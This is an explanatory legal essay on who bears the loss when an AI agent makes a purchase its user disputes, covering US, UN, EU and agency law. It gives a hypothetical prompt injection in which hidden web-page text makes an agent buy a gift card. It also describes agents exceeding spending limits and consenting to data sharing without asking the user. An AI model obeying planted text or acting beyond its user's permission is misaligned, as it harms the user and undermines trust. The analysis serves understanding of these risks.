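# Proving that a human authorized an AI agent's action

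## What a dispute over an AI agent's action turns on

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions for a user, such as buying, paying or signing, without the user performing each step. The user may be a person or a firm. People usually ask whether the user authorized an action only when she objects to it, for example when she disputes a charge on a statement or a contract in her name. Someone then has to show that she authorized it without the usual proof, such as her signature or her own click on the checkout button. The only evidence is an instruction she gave earlier, a stored card or password, and the choices the software made in between.

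Few courts have ruled on a dispute over an AI agent's action. Lawyers mostly reason by analogy from rules on electronic signatures, human agents and unauthorized payments. Legislators and judges made those rules for people and much simpler machines.

Consumers already have agents that can pay. On 13 November 2026 OpenAI launched a wallet that lets its agents charge a user's card. The wallet is initially available only to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States, and every purchase goes through a security check, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). Four days later Google made Tasks, the mode in which its Gemini assistant runs errands, free in six countries, as Woodward announced in *Put Gemini to work for you* (2026). Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026) reports that Gemini can now shop and check out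 through Google Pay, with a hard spending cap if the user sets one beforehand, though Google is releasing some of the new features in the United States first. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, reported that United Airlines will block agents from booking tickets, that Amazon stops them from buying on its platform, and that the financial firms Schwab and JPMorgan are also blocking them.

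### From an instruction to a charge

A purchase of this kind starts with an instruction, usually a sentence or two of ordinary language, sometimes with settings such as a spending cap or a list of permitted shops. The instruction leaves out most of what the person wants. For example, someone who asks for a cheap flight rarely adds that the layover must be long enough to make the connection.

The agent then needs a credential that a shop or a bank will accept. Gemini can use passwords and payment cards that the user has already stored with Google. In ChatGPT Wallet, the user adds a card once. After she approves a purchase, the card network issues a payment token, which is a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date. This hides the real number from the shop and the agent, making it harder to steal, but the token does not show whether the user wanted the goods.

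The agent makes choices between the user's instruction and the checkout. In one of Google's examples, Gemini compared USB-C chargers, asked the user about wattage and color, and found a discount code that saved $10. Any agent doing such a task also decides some things without asking, such as which shops to look at and what counts as a good enough match. The underlying model generates each step from all the text it is given, which includes the user's instruction, the web pages the agent has opened and the results of its earlier steps. Words on a web page therefore reach the model in much the same form as the user's own words, and the model can mistake one for the other.

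Finally, the shop's website takes the order, and the user's bank approves or declines the charge. They usually see a valid card or token, an amount, and their fraud software's assessment of the visit, but not the user's instruction, which stays with the company that runs the agent. Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, points out that retailers tuned their defenses to stop automated checkout, so those defenses may also refuse purchases the user wanted. OpenAI asks sites to recognize Web Bot Auth, a method for verifying signed requests from bots. A shop that does so can tell whose bot is visiting, but not what the user asked for. Signed mandates, which are cryptographically signed records of what a user allowed an AI agent to buy or pay, are meant to provide some of that missing information. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent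 spends your money* (2026) expresses doubt that such records help much once an agent has bought something the user did not approve.

### The parties

The transaction is between the user and the merchant, who sells the goods or the ticket. The agent provider, OpenAI or Google in these examples, supplies and runs the AI agent. It probably holds the fullest record of what happened, since both the instruction and the agent's steps pass through its systems. The user's bank holds her account or issued her card. A card network such as Visa carries the payment between the banks under its own rules, which also cover chargebacks, the reversals of card payments. There may also be an outsider, such as a thief, who caused the dispute and whom nobody can find.

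Consumers will often complain to their bank first. US law requires a bank to investigate when a consumer notifies it of an error in an electronic transfer, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook, a Federal Reserve publication. So a bank employee reviewing a file will often be the first to decide whether someone authorized an AI agent's purchase, and a judge will consider the question much later, if ever.

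Lawyers disagree about how much of this is unsettled. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm note, treats the dispute between a user and her bank as largely settled in the United States. A user who gives her credentials to a third party, human or AI, is responsible for the resulting transactions unless she had told the bank she was withdrawing permission or the bank breached its own security procedures. Goodwin sees the real risk in the dispute between the user and the agent provider, which no statute resolves. Another US firm, Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), had been less sure about the banks in January. It asked whether a customer authorizes an AI agent's purchase of 260 chicken nuggets with her debit card by providing the card number.

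Visa will handle disputes over agents' purchases under the rules it uses for any other transaction, beginning with what the consumer intended, Global News reported. But Jack Forestell, the Visa executive who explained this, allowed that a case might be different if the problem arose between the consumer and the merchant, where the agent acts. He told Fortune (2026) that the consumer's intent and the merchant's processing could both be in order when "something happened in the middle that caused a problem."

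### Four questions in one word

People who argue about whether a user "authorized" a purchase are often arguing about different things. The word covers at least four questions:

1. Who gave the instruction?
2. What did the instruction permit?
3. Did the act fall within what it permitted?
4. If nobody can show the answer, who bears the loss?

Authentication is the main way to find out who gave an instruction. It checks a person's identity or that a credential is genuine, for example with a password or fingerprint. Authorization is the person's permission for the act itself, and authentication alone does not establish it. In Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, Aaron Painter, who runs the identity-verification company Nametag, says that shoppers don't have to prove who they are again after logging in, so if somebody else gets into the account, the retailer "can't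 help but think it's you". Painter has a remedy to sell, but the gap is real. A check can also fail when the user did give permission, as when a fraud filter declines a purchase the user asked for.

Determining what the instruction permitted requires interpreting it in light of the user's words, her settings, what the provider's screens told her, and perhaps what anyone making such a request would take for granted. Determining whether the act fell within that permission also requires a reliable account of what the agent did. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* suggests that companies keep logs of what an agent did, when and why, partly because such logs could help to show that the user authorized the agent to act. But unless a log also preserves the user's exact words, it is better evidence of what the agent did than of what the user permitted. For example, it can prove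 that an agent paid $740 without settling whether the user meant $500 as a firm limit or only as the price she hoped to pay.

The party with the burden of proof on a fact must convince the decision-maker of it, and loses on that fact if the evidence is insufficient. Suppose a user denies having asked for a purchase, and the agent provider deleted its log after a month. If the bank has to prove that she authorized the payment, it loses, even though she may have asked for the purchase, whereas she has to pay if the burden is on her, even though she may be telling the truth. The rule matters most when nobody can find out what happened, which may be common with AI agents because the party with the burden often doesn't have the records. For example, a bank may have to prove what its customer permitted when an agent provider that has no contract with the bank has the only copy of the instruction.

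### Permission in advance and permission on the spot

The four questions can be much easier or harder to answer depending on when the user gave her permission. A specific approval is permission for one identified act, given when its terms are known. ChatGPT Wallet currently works this way. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then confirms the purchase biometrically, for example with her fingerprint or Face ID. This leaves a record of what she allowed the agent to buy. The biometric check authenticates her, and the screen she reviewed shows what she approved. But the approval is only as informative as the screen, and a buyer who saw an item and a total may not have seen the seller's return terms.

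A standing delegation is permission given in advance for a series or class of future acts. "Keep the printer in ink, up to $60 a month" is one. So is a request for any flight under a certain price, if the agent may buy whichever one it picks without checking back. The user has then approved a class of tickets and will learn which one the agent bought only after the purchase. A spending cap on such a delegation limits only the amount the agent may spend.

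Companies are starting with approvals and plan to move toward delegations. Constantin reported that OpenAI expects users to eventually let their agents handle purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. Visa likewise expects that at first, in most transactions, the agent will notify the consumer and wait for her approval. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* quotes Forestell on a later stage, when the user has approved a thousand purchases and the agent asks, "Do you want me to just not check?" A user who agrees no longer has to approve each purchase, but she also gives up the record each approval would have left, so any later dispute has to rely on her original instructions.

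### Dana's flight

An invented case helps distinguish the four questions. Dana, a consumer, has stored a means of payment in her account with an agent provider. She tells her agent to book a return flight for under $500, and the agent may buy the ticket without showing it to her first. The case leaves open where she lives and whether she pays by debit card, credit card or bank transfer, because the rules depend on both. In each of the case's four variants, Dana finds a charge she objects to.

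In variant A, a thief logs in to Dana's account with her stolen password and starts an agent, which buys what the thief tells it to buy. The agent may work perfectly, but Dana didn't instruct it. The records are misleading about who gave the instruction because they show Dana's account, password and stored card.

In variant B, Dana's own agent books a flight for $740. Nobody disputes that she gave the instruction, and its limit is clear. The question is whether the booking fell within what she permitted, and it did not, because $740 is over the limit. It is harder to decide how much that should count against the airline and the bank, which never saw the limit and received what looked like an ordinary order for a $740 ticket.

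Variant C begins in the same way, but while comparing fares the agent opens a web page containing hidden text with a command to buy a $400 gift card, and it buys the card. Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection. Like the $740 ticket, the purchase raises the question of whether the act fell within the instruction, because a gift card is not a flight. It also raises the question of who gave the instruction, as a stolen login does. This case is odder because Dana started the agent herself and every credential was hers, but the words that led to the purchase came from a stranger. A $500 spending cap would not have stopped the $400 purchase.

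In variant D the agent does what it was told and books a return flight for $480, but with a connection that no passenger could make. Goodwin uses a similar example, in which the traveler has one hour between flights to clear customs and recheck her bags. The dispute is over what the instruction permitted. Dana can argue that a request for a flight includes an unspoken condition that the ticket be usable. The provider can answer that nobody can list every contingency in advance, that she set one condition, about price, and that the agent met it. If unspoken conditions count, it is not obvious which ones. Goodwin raises the choice between a refundable fare and a final sale, and asks whether a provider may treat a purchase as authorized once the most important conditions are met or must ask the user to approve the merchant's terms every time. The firm observes that asking every time is safer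 for the provider but makes the product less attractive.

The bank employee who opens Dana's complaint does not know which variant this is. The file contains a genuine credential, an approved charge and Dana's statement that she never agreed to it. It would look much the same if she had asked for exactly the flight she got and then changed her mind. Goodwin warns merchants that, because users' delegations are so often imprecise, a consumer who merely regrets a purchase can plausibly argue that the agent went too far. Telling these cases apart requires Dana's exact instruction, the login history and the pages the agent read. Dana, the airline and the bank may have none of these, and if the provider has not kept them either, who pays depends on who has the burden of proof.

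## When electronic signature law treats an automated act as a person's own

If Dana asks the airline for her money back, the airline will answer that she bought the ticket. That is a claim about a contract, so in the United States the first laws to check are the statutes on electronic contracts. Congress passed the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (E-SIGN) in June 2000. The states have a model statute, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999). According to the law firm Proskauer, every state except New York has adopted UETA, and in those states it generally takes precedence over E-SIGN. New York's statute does not mention automated agents, and Proskauer thinks courts there might fall back on E-SIGN.

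A court would ask whether a contract can exist when no human reviewed the purchase, then whether the purchase was Dana's act, and then whether she can undo it as a mistake. The statutes are clear on the first question but leave most of the other two to other law.

### Contracts that no human reviewed

*Spirits in a Material World* (Kerr, 1999) explains why lawyers once doubted that software could make a contract. A program is not a legal person and cannot form an intention to contract, so when two programs exchange an offer and an acceptance, it is hard to find the meeting of minds that contract law traditionally requires.

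Section 14 of UETA removes this objection by allowing the electronic agents of two parties to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a human being. The Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts* follows Section 14 almost word for word. In a comment on the section, the UETA drafters explained that the missing intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine."

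The statute defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to one without review by an individual. According to Proskauer, AI agents arguably qualify, and an agent that buys a flight without first showing it to the user seems a clear example. An agent that stops for the user's approval is easier to handle, because the drafters treated a click on "I agree" as an electronic signature if the person intends to be bound by it.

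Under E-SIGN, 15 U.S.C. § 7001(h) (which some summaries miscite as 7001(e)), a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped form it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound." Congress did not define that phrase. An essay on the clause by the AI company TinyFish reports that a Senate committee working on an earlier version of the bill regarded attribution as a matter for existing common law.

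Because of the word "solely", these rules defeat only the argument that a contract fails because no human looked at it, so validity does not settle attribution. In variant A, a thief logs in to Dana's account and has an agent buy a ticket. The airline can show that software may form a contract without human review, but Dana objects that the contract isn't hers. Section 14 does not resolve that objection, because it refers to the electronic agents "of the parties" and so assumes that it is already known whose agent placed the order.

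### Whose act it was

Section 9 of UETA attributes an electronic record or signature to a person if it was "the act of the person." The UETA drafters explained that a person's acts include those of her human agents and those of an electronic agent, which they described as her tool. They gave three examples: a person types her name on an emailed purchase order, her employee types it with her authority, or her computer sends an order because she programmed it to reorder when inventory data fell within set parameters.

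A party may prove the act "in any manner," including by showing how well a security procedure identified the sender. This covers most of the evidence an AI agent leaves, such as login records and payment tokens. The drafters expected security procedures to matter most when someone claims that a hacker intervened, and noted that a weak procedure is still evidence but carries less weight. The other side may respond with evidence of forgery. Section 9 creates no presumption that an order came from the person whose password accompanied it. A party that relies on a contract ordinarily has to prove it, so in variant A the airline would have to prove that Dana, or someone or something acting for her, placed the order.

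The comparison with a tool suited the reordering software of the 1990s. A firm that used such a program had decided in advance what would trigger an order and what the order would contain, so anyone could learn what the firm intended by reading the settings. TinyFish argues that this is why attribution caused so little trouble for 25 years. It contrasts those programs with an AI agent in a controlled study accepted to CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction. Researchers asked the agent to subscribe to a creator on a mock website. Nobody had decided whether to share the user's data for personalized advertising, but the agent concluded that the site required it and consented without checking with the user.

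The drafters also wanted courts to ascribe an order to "the person operating or programing the machine," not to the machine. In their inventory example, one firm both operates and programs it. Dana operates her agent, but the agent provider programmed it. Proskauer points out that a user and a developer may have different interests, for instance if the developer designs an agent to favor a partner store whose prices are worse for the user. It doubts that a modest conflict of this kind would shift responsibility for a purchase from the user to the developer, but expects larger conflicts to raise harder questions.

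The UETA drafters assumed that software could act only within its preset programming, but wrote that developments in artificial intelligence might produce electronic agents able "to act autonomously, and not just automatically." They suggested that courts could then interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly, but did not say how. A court could take the remark as a reason to apply the statute to AI agents or as a reason to be careful about calling them tools.

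Under section 9(b), the effect of a record attributed to a person depends on the context, the parties' agreement and other law. A court could therefore find that the order for a $740 ticket was Dana's act and still have to decide whether it binds her. The drafters stated more boldly in a prefatory note that the actions of electronic agents "will bind the user of the machine," with or without human review. Proskauer gives this sentence some weight. But the drafters also explained in the note that UETA is not a general contracting statute and leaves attribution and mistake to other law, and the text that legislatures enacted is more cautious. The sentence probably means only that a user can't escape a contract just because no human reviewed the agent's action.

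Kerr disagreed with the legislators' approach and preferred to borrow from the law of agency, which already has rules for human agents who exceed their instructions. UETA allows those rules to apply, since section 9 does not change the existing law of attribution.

### Undoing a mistake

Section 10 of UETA gives an individual a narrow right to undo a transaction if she herself made an error while dealing with another person's electronic agent and had no chance to prevent or correct it through that agent. For example, Dana books directly on an airline's website, types 10 passengers instead of 1, and is charged without seeing a review page. She can avoid the purchase if she promptly notifies the airline of the error, follows its reasonable instructions for returning what she received, and has not used or benefited from the tickets. The airline can't remove this right in its terms, but it can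 prevent the right from arising by adding a confirmation screen, as the drafters hoped businesses would.

The right does not cover a mistake by the software, which the UETA drafters called a "system error" in their comment and left to other rules. The Future of Privacy Forum reads section 10 more broadly. It suggests that users may avoid purchases made by AI agents if nobody gave them a chance to prevent or correct an error, even if the user made the error. That seems backwards, because the section covers only an error "made by the individual." The Forum's advice that providers build in confirmation prompts is still sensible.

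Dana could argue that section 10 covers her because the AI agent is the provider's electronic agent instead of her own. If she typed $5,000 when she meant $500, she would then have made an error in dealing with another person's software. But section 10 concerns errors in transmissions between the parties to a transaction, and the other party to the ticket purchase is the airline. For that purchase the AI agent is her tool, at least under the drafters' account of tools.

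A system error can still let a party avoid a transaction if the parties agreed to use a security procedure to detect errors. That party must have followed the procedure, and the other must have failed to follow it when doing so would have caught the error. Few consumers have such an agreement with an airline today. The rule might apply to a merchant that agreed to check each order against a signed mandate but didn't.

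In other cases, section 10 refers the court to the parties' contract and the general law of mistake. American courts usually let a party escape a contract because of her own mistake only if the mistake concerned a basic assumption of the deal and she did not bear the risk of it. They also usually require either that the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. The outcome can therefore depend heavily on what the merchant could have noticed.

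It is unclear how to apply a test of knowledge when software makes the deal. TinyFish describes a 2020 decision in which Singapore's Court of Appeal held trading firms to cryptocurrency trades that their programs had made at about 250 times the market rate. To decide whether a mistake excused the trades, the court looked at what the programmer had known, since a deterministic program does only what its programmer wrote it to do. The judges made clear that their reasoning was about deterministic programs. The test is harder to apply to an AI agent, because its developer knows nothing about Dana's flight and Dana doesn't know what fares the agent compared.

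### The defenses UETA left out

According to TinyFish, a working group sent UETA's drafters a preliminary memorandum in 1999 whose approach would have given users more protection. It favored treating an electronic agent's operations as the user's own acts, while keeping defenses for lack of authority, malfunction, hijacking and "unpredictable operation." Sections 9 and 10 of UETA list none of these as a defense, so a user who wants to raise one has to rely on the other law to which UETA defers.

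Under the proposal, Dana could have pleaded malfunction or lack of authority over the $740 ticket in variant B, and hijacking over the gift card in variant C, where hidden text on a web page misled the agent. But the airline would lose a sale because of something that happened inside software it could not inspect, and merchants could face customers who changed their minds and claimed that their agents had acted unpredictably. TinyFish cites Ayres and Balkin for the opposite position. They argue that contract law depends on outward conduct, not private intentions, so someone who deploys an AI agent to make contracts cannot escape those contracts by pleading that she didn't know what it was doing.

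Virginia has a rule between these two. Under the Code of Virginia's *Offer and acceptance; electronic agents* (2000), two electronic agents can form a contract, but a court "may grant appropriate relief" if their operations resulted from "fraud, electronic mistake, or the like." Unlike section 10 of UETA, the rule does not require a human to have made the error or automatically rule out relief if there was a confirmation screen, and it lets the judge choose a remedy that fits the case. The section does not define "electronic mistake," so it is hard to predict whether a poor choice by an AI agent would count. The rule is part of Virginia's version of the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act, which covers deals such as software licenses, so it could help a Virginian whose agent bought the wrong software subscription but not the wrong flight.

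### Dana's tickets under the US rules

In variant B, where the agent pays $740 against a limit of $500, the missing human review does not make the contract invalid. It is less clear whether the purchase is attributable to Dana, because in all the drafters' examples the software does what its owner set it to do. Dana can argue that a purchase over her limit was not her act. The airline can reply that the drafters expected anyone who uses a tool to answer for its results, and that Dana chose to use this one. The airline's argument is probably stronger, because her limit was a private instruction to her own software. A court that applied agency law would also have to consider apparent authority, which depends on what Dana led the airline to believe.

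The law of mistake is unlikely to help Dana either. The airline saw an order at an ordinary price and had no reason to suspect a mistake. If the order had included a machine-readable limit of $500, the airline would have had reason to know of the mistake, and her position would be much stronger. Without that, she may have to keep the ticket and claim her loss from the agent provider. Proskauer describes the same recourse for a user whose agent spends £250 on running shoes after she asked for a pair under $100. It warns that the developer's terms of service will usually disclaim responsibility, though a court may refuse to enforce a term it finds unconscionable.

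Dana has a better argument from mistake in variant D, the ticket with the impossible connection, than in variant B. An airline that sells both flights as one journey has the timetable, and it arguably has reason to know that nobody wants a connection they are bound to miss. However, the purchase is more clearly her act than the one in variant B, because the price was within her limit and she can't say that the agent disobeyed any instruction she spelled out. The rules could therefore free Dana from the ticket in variant D, which her agent bought as instructed, but hold her to the one in variant B, which it bought in breach of her instructions.

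In variant D, the airline can still argue that Dana made no mistake about the arrival and departure times, because they were on the page when the agent bought the ticket. This argument depends on a court treating what the agent processed as something Dana knew. A court that accepts the comparison with a tool might refuse, since a tool has no knowledge. If the agent combined separate tickets from two airlines, neither seller could see that the connection was impossible, so Dana's position would be about the same as in variant B.

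### The UN Model Law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. A model law is a template for national legislation and binds nobody until a country enacts it. This one applies to any computer system that can act without requiring human review, including systems whose output nobody can predict exactly. Article 5, which is close to section 14 of UETA, bars courts from refusing to enforce a contract solely because no human reviewed the actions that formed it.

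Under Article 7, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions, that procedure governs. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and a court may not deny attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected. In the official guide, UNCITRAL (2025) explains that the aim is to find the person with the strongest link to the action, based on factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The user need not have known about the particular action.

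The guide distinguishes attribution from authentication and liability, which lawyers often confuse with it. Article 7 links an output to a person instead of to the machine, but it does not help verify that a message came from a particular person. It leaves liability to other law. The drafters also assumed, unlike their predecessors in the 1990s, that people would often use systems run by someone else. They left untouched the law of agency and any claim a user might have against the company that runs the system.

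Article 8, which is optional, covers unexpected actions by automated systems. When one party uses such a system, the other party cannot rely on its action if the user could not reasonably have expected that action and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The parties can agree on a different rule. UNCITRAL's guide starts from the principle that whoever uses an automated system in trade bears the risk of its output, and presents article 8 as a way to soften that principle. The article covers programming errors, outside interference, and systems that work as designed but produce a surprising result.

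Some participants in the drafting thought article 8 unnecessary, or even harmful if it disturbed a country's own law of mistake. Others thought it would be useful where existing law was limited, and the article was put in brackets as a compromise. It departs from UNCITRAL's usual policy that the same contract law should apply whether people deal on paper or through machines. It also sets no burden of proof, so a country that adopts it still has to decide who loses when nobody can show what the user expected.

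Article 7 attributes both tickets to Dana because she used the agent to book flights. Article 8 could help her with one of them. In variant B, she probably could not have expected the agent to ignore a clear limit, unless the provider had warned her that it might. According to the guide, information given to the user about the system is relevant, but may not be decisive if she could not readily understand it. But Dana fails the second condition, because the airline had no way of knowing about her limit. In variant D, she might succeed, because an airline that sold the whole journey should have known that no customer expects an impossible connection. The Model Law thus leads to much the same results as the American law of mistake, in fewer steps. Consumer protection law overrides the Model Law and could leave Dana better off in some countries.

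Countries have been quick to adopt UNCITRAL's rules before. Its 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce was in force in more than 90 states by 2024. In August 2025, the European Commission was considering several options for the new text, including integrating it into EU law or issuing softer measures such as recommendations and voluntary contract terms (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission seeks to address legal uncertainty of AI-driven automated contracts*).

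### Contract terms for businesses

Businesses that don't want to wait for legislation can settle some of this by contract. The European Law Institute, which drafts proposals for legal reform, is preparing model terms with UNCITRAL. In *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, the project's reporters, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), write that legislation based on the Model Law will probably take time. Their working draft of 28 May 2026 covers only dealings between businesses and does not yet have the Institute's approval.

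The draft starts with the user bearing the legal effects of her system's actions, then offers ways to exclude an "unexpected outcome." It has three alternative definitions of that phrase:

- an action outside the parameters or purposes set in the contract between the parties
- an action that the parties could not reasonably expect
- an action that deviates from the parameters or objectives the user set

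Suppose Dana's employer has such a contract with a travel agency, and the employer's agent books the $740 flight. Under the last definition, the booking is unexpected because it broke the employer's own $500 limit, even if the travel agency never saw that limit. Under the first, the employer is protected only if the contract contained the limit. The travel agency would presumably insist on the first definition or raise its prices.

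The parties can also negotiate whether the user must give notice to avoid being bound by an unexpected outcome. In one version of the attribution term, she is automatically not bound. In another, she is bound unless she promptly tells the other party that she rejects the outcome, so she cannot wait to see whether the deal turns out well. A third version lets her object to an action she could not reasonably have expected. The parties then review it together and may decide that she is not bound. These terms bind only the businesses that agree to them, so they would not affect a bank that had already processed the payment.

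### Qualified signatures in the European Union

Under the EU's eIDAS Regulation of 2014, a court may not reject an electronic signature as evidence solely because it is electronic or falls short of the highest standard, the qualified electronic signature. A qualified signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one, and every member state must recognize it. To create one, the signer needs a certificate from a supervised provider that has checked her identity, and a certified device or service that protects her signing key. The signature must also reveal any later change to the document.

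Only a human being can be a signatory under eIDAS, so an AI agent cannot have its own qualified signature. It is doubtful whether an agent could use Dana's, because the regulation requires that she can, with a high level of confidence, keep the means of signing under her sole control. An agent that could sign on its own would make that control uncertain.

She could instead put a qualified signature on her instruction to the agent. That would be strong evidence that she approved those exact words, and in variant B it would make the $500 limit hard to dispute. It would not help in variant D, where everyone agrees on the words but disputes whether "a return flight" means one a passenger can actually take. eIDAS doesn't settle that question, because it leaves the formation and validity of contracts to other EU law and to the member states.

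## Actual authority, apparent authority and ratification in agency law

UETA leaves other law to settle many disputes over whose act a purchase was. The most important is agency law, which determines when one person's act binds another. The agent acts for the principal and deals with a third party, which in Dana's case is the airline. American judges developed these rules case by case, and they often turn to the summary in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), which has no legal force until a court adopts it. English courts use broadly the same concepts.

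### Software as an instrument or as an agent

Under the Restatement, agency begins when one person agrees that another will act on her behalf and under her control, and the other agrees to do so. Both must be persons, meaning human beings or bodies such as companies that can hold rights and owe duties. A computer program is neither, and a comment in the Restatement describes programs as instruments of the people who use them. According to the comment, a program's malfunction has the same legal consequences for the user as the malfunction of any other instrument, even if nobody foresaw it. The comment covers only programs as they were when it was written.

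So an AI agent, despite its name, is not an agent in law. One solution is to treat the software as Dana's instrument, as the drafters do. The $740 booking is then her own act, as if she had clicked the button herself, and whether the software had authority doesn't matter. To escape the contract, she needs some other ground, such as mistake.

The other way is to apply agency rules by analogy, as if the software were a human assistant. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, describes a proposal by the Stanford academic Lauren Scholz to treat programs as "constructive agents" when they make contracts, without granting them legal personality. An article in Communications of the ACM goes further and proposes giving sufficiently sophisticated programs the standing of legal agents, to protect both their users and the people who deal with them.

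In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) doubt that courts should apply agency law directly to software, because much of that law relies on incentives and penalties designed for people. They would use it as a list of harms for engineers to prevent. Kolt (2026) also uses agency law to identify problems with AI agents, such as how much discretion they have, but warns that monitoring and enforcement may not work on systems that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret.

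The choice matters to Dana because only the analogy lets her defend herself by arguing that the agent had no authority. That defense could leave the airline worse off than if she had used a human agent. A person who wrongly claims authority to act for someone else is usually liable to the third party for the resulting loss. An AI agent has no assets, so if Dana doesn't have to pay, the airline can only try to recover from the agent provider.

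### Courts have mostly seen a tool

Courts have so far tended to treat software as a tool, but the best-known cases do not involve a user who disowned an AI agent's purchase.

*Quoine v. B2C2* is a Singapore decision on cryptocurrency trades made at 250 times the market rate. A technical fault cut the exchange, Quoine, off from outside market prices, and traders' programs then made deals that hugely favored one of its customers, the trading firm B2C2. Quoine reversed the trades and B2C2 sued. According to Gilbert + Tobin, Quoine argued that human traders would have noticed the absurd price, so the court should treat the programs as legal agents and attribute their knowledge to the people using them, but the judges refused.

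The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) held that Quoine's own terms made a filled order irreversible. It also explained that one party's mistake about a term makes a contract void only if the other party actually knew of the mistake. If the other party didn't know but should have, a court may set the contract aside only if that party also behaved unconscionably. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* explains that the court considered what the programmer knew throughout the period from programming until the parties formed the contract. Four judges were in the majority, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020). The fifth, Lord Mance, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. His test would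 suit AI agents better because it doesn't require a programmer to have known anything about the deal.

In Canada, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him that a passenger could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket, but the airline's policy did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada denied liability for what its chatbot told customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) read this as an argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission." He found that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. The case gives little guidance on purchases by a buyer's agent, because it was a small claim about negligent misrepresentation (carelessly giving someone false information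 that they rely on) and the software belonged to the seller.

In the most recent decision, *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the Ninth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to apply the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating Amazon's site. Amazon sued under the Act and a similar California law and won a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending trial. The appeals court vacated the injunction on 4 August 2026. The Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization, and Judge Smith (2026) wrote in *Amazon.com Services,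 LLC v. Perplexity AI* that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes," so the user accessed Amazon's computers with the assistant's help.

Perplexity had argued that any intent the assistant might have belongs to the user. Amazon replied that the assistant acts autonomously and that its actions should count as Perplexity's, because Perplexity's servers direct it. A provider and a user could make the same two arguments against each other over an unwanted purchase. The ruling favors the provider's side, but Smith limited it. The Act is mainly a criminal statute, so the court read any ambiguity against liability. The judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the existing record. They left open whether other facts might show that Perplexity controls the assistant more closely, and whether it could be liable in other contexts, including tort. Amazon asked the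 full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). An airline could quote the word "tool" against Dana, but the court did not consider whether a user must pay for what the tool buys.

### Actual authority

If a court applies agency rules by analogy, it will start with actual authority. An agent has actual authority if she reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated to her, that the principal wants her to do the act. The party relying on the authority generally has to prove it, and here that party is the airline, which has never seen Dana's instruction.

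No instruction covers everything, so actual authority includes implied authority to fill the gaps reasonably. Desai and Riedl imagine an employer who, at 3 p.m., hands an assistant an urgent document that must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning, then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, though UPS would have charged $100 and the postal service $75. He probably had authority, because all he knew was that the matter was urgent. A principal who gives an agent wide discretion is bound by the agent's reasonable choices, even if she later regrets them.

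This test is awkward to apply to software because it requires the agent to actually hold the belief as well as have good grounds for it. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) suggests a general solution, which is to judge AI programs by objective standards instead of looking for intentions they do not have. A court could then ask whether a competent human assistant, given the same instruction and information, would have thought that Dana wanted the purchase. To answer that, the court would need her exact words and a record of what the agent saw.

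Sometimes an agent clearly lacks authority. In 2025 the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler, whose article Desai and Riedl cite, asked OpenAI's agent to find cheap eggs, and it spent $31 on a dozen. A person asked only to find a price has no authority to buy.

In variant B, Dana set a limit of $500, and no reasonable assistant would read that as permission to spend $740. In variant C, the agent lacked actual authority because only the principal's communications can create it, and the hidden text came from a stranger. Similarly, a human assistant who read "buy a gift card" on a shop sign would not mistake it for an order from her employer.

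Variant D is harder because the answer may depend on whether the agent noticed that the connection was impossible. Any competent assistant knows that Dana wants a flight she can take, so an agent that noticed the problem had no authority to book that flight. But if the agent overlooked it, a court might find that the agent had authority to book flights under $500 and did the job badly. The contract would then bind Dana, and her complaint would be against whoever is responsible for the agent's carelessness.

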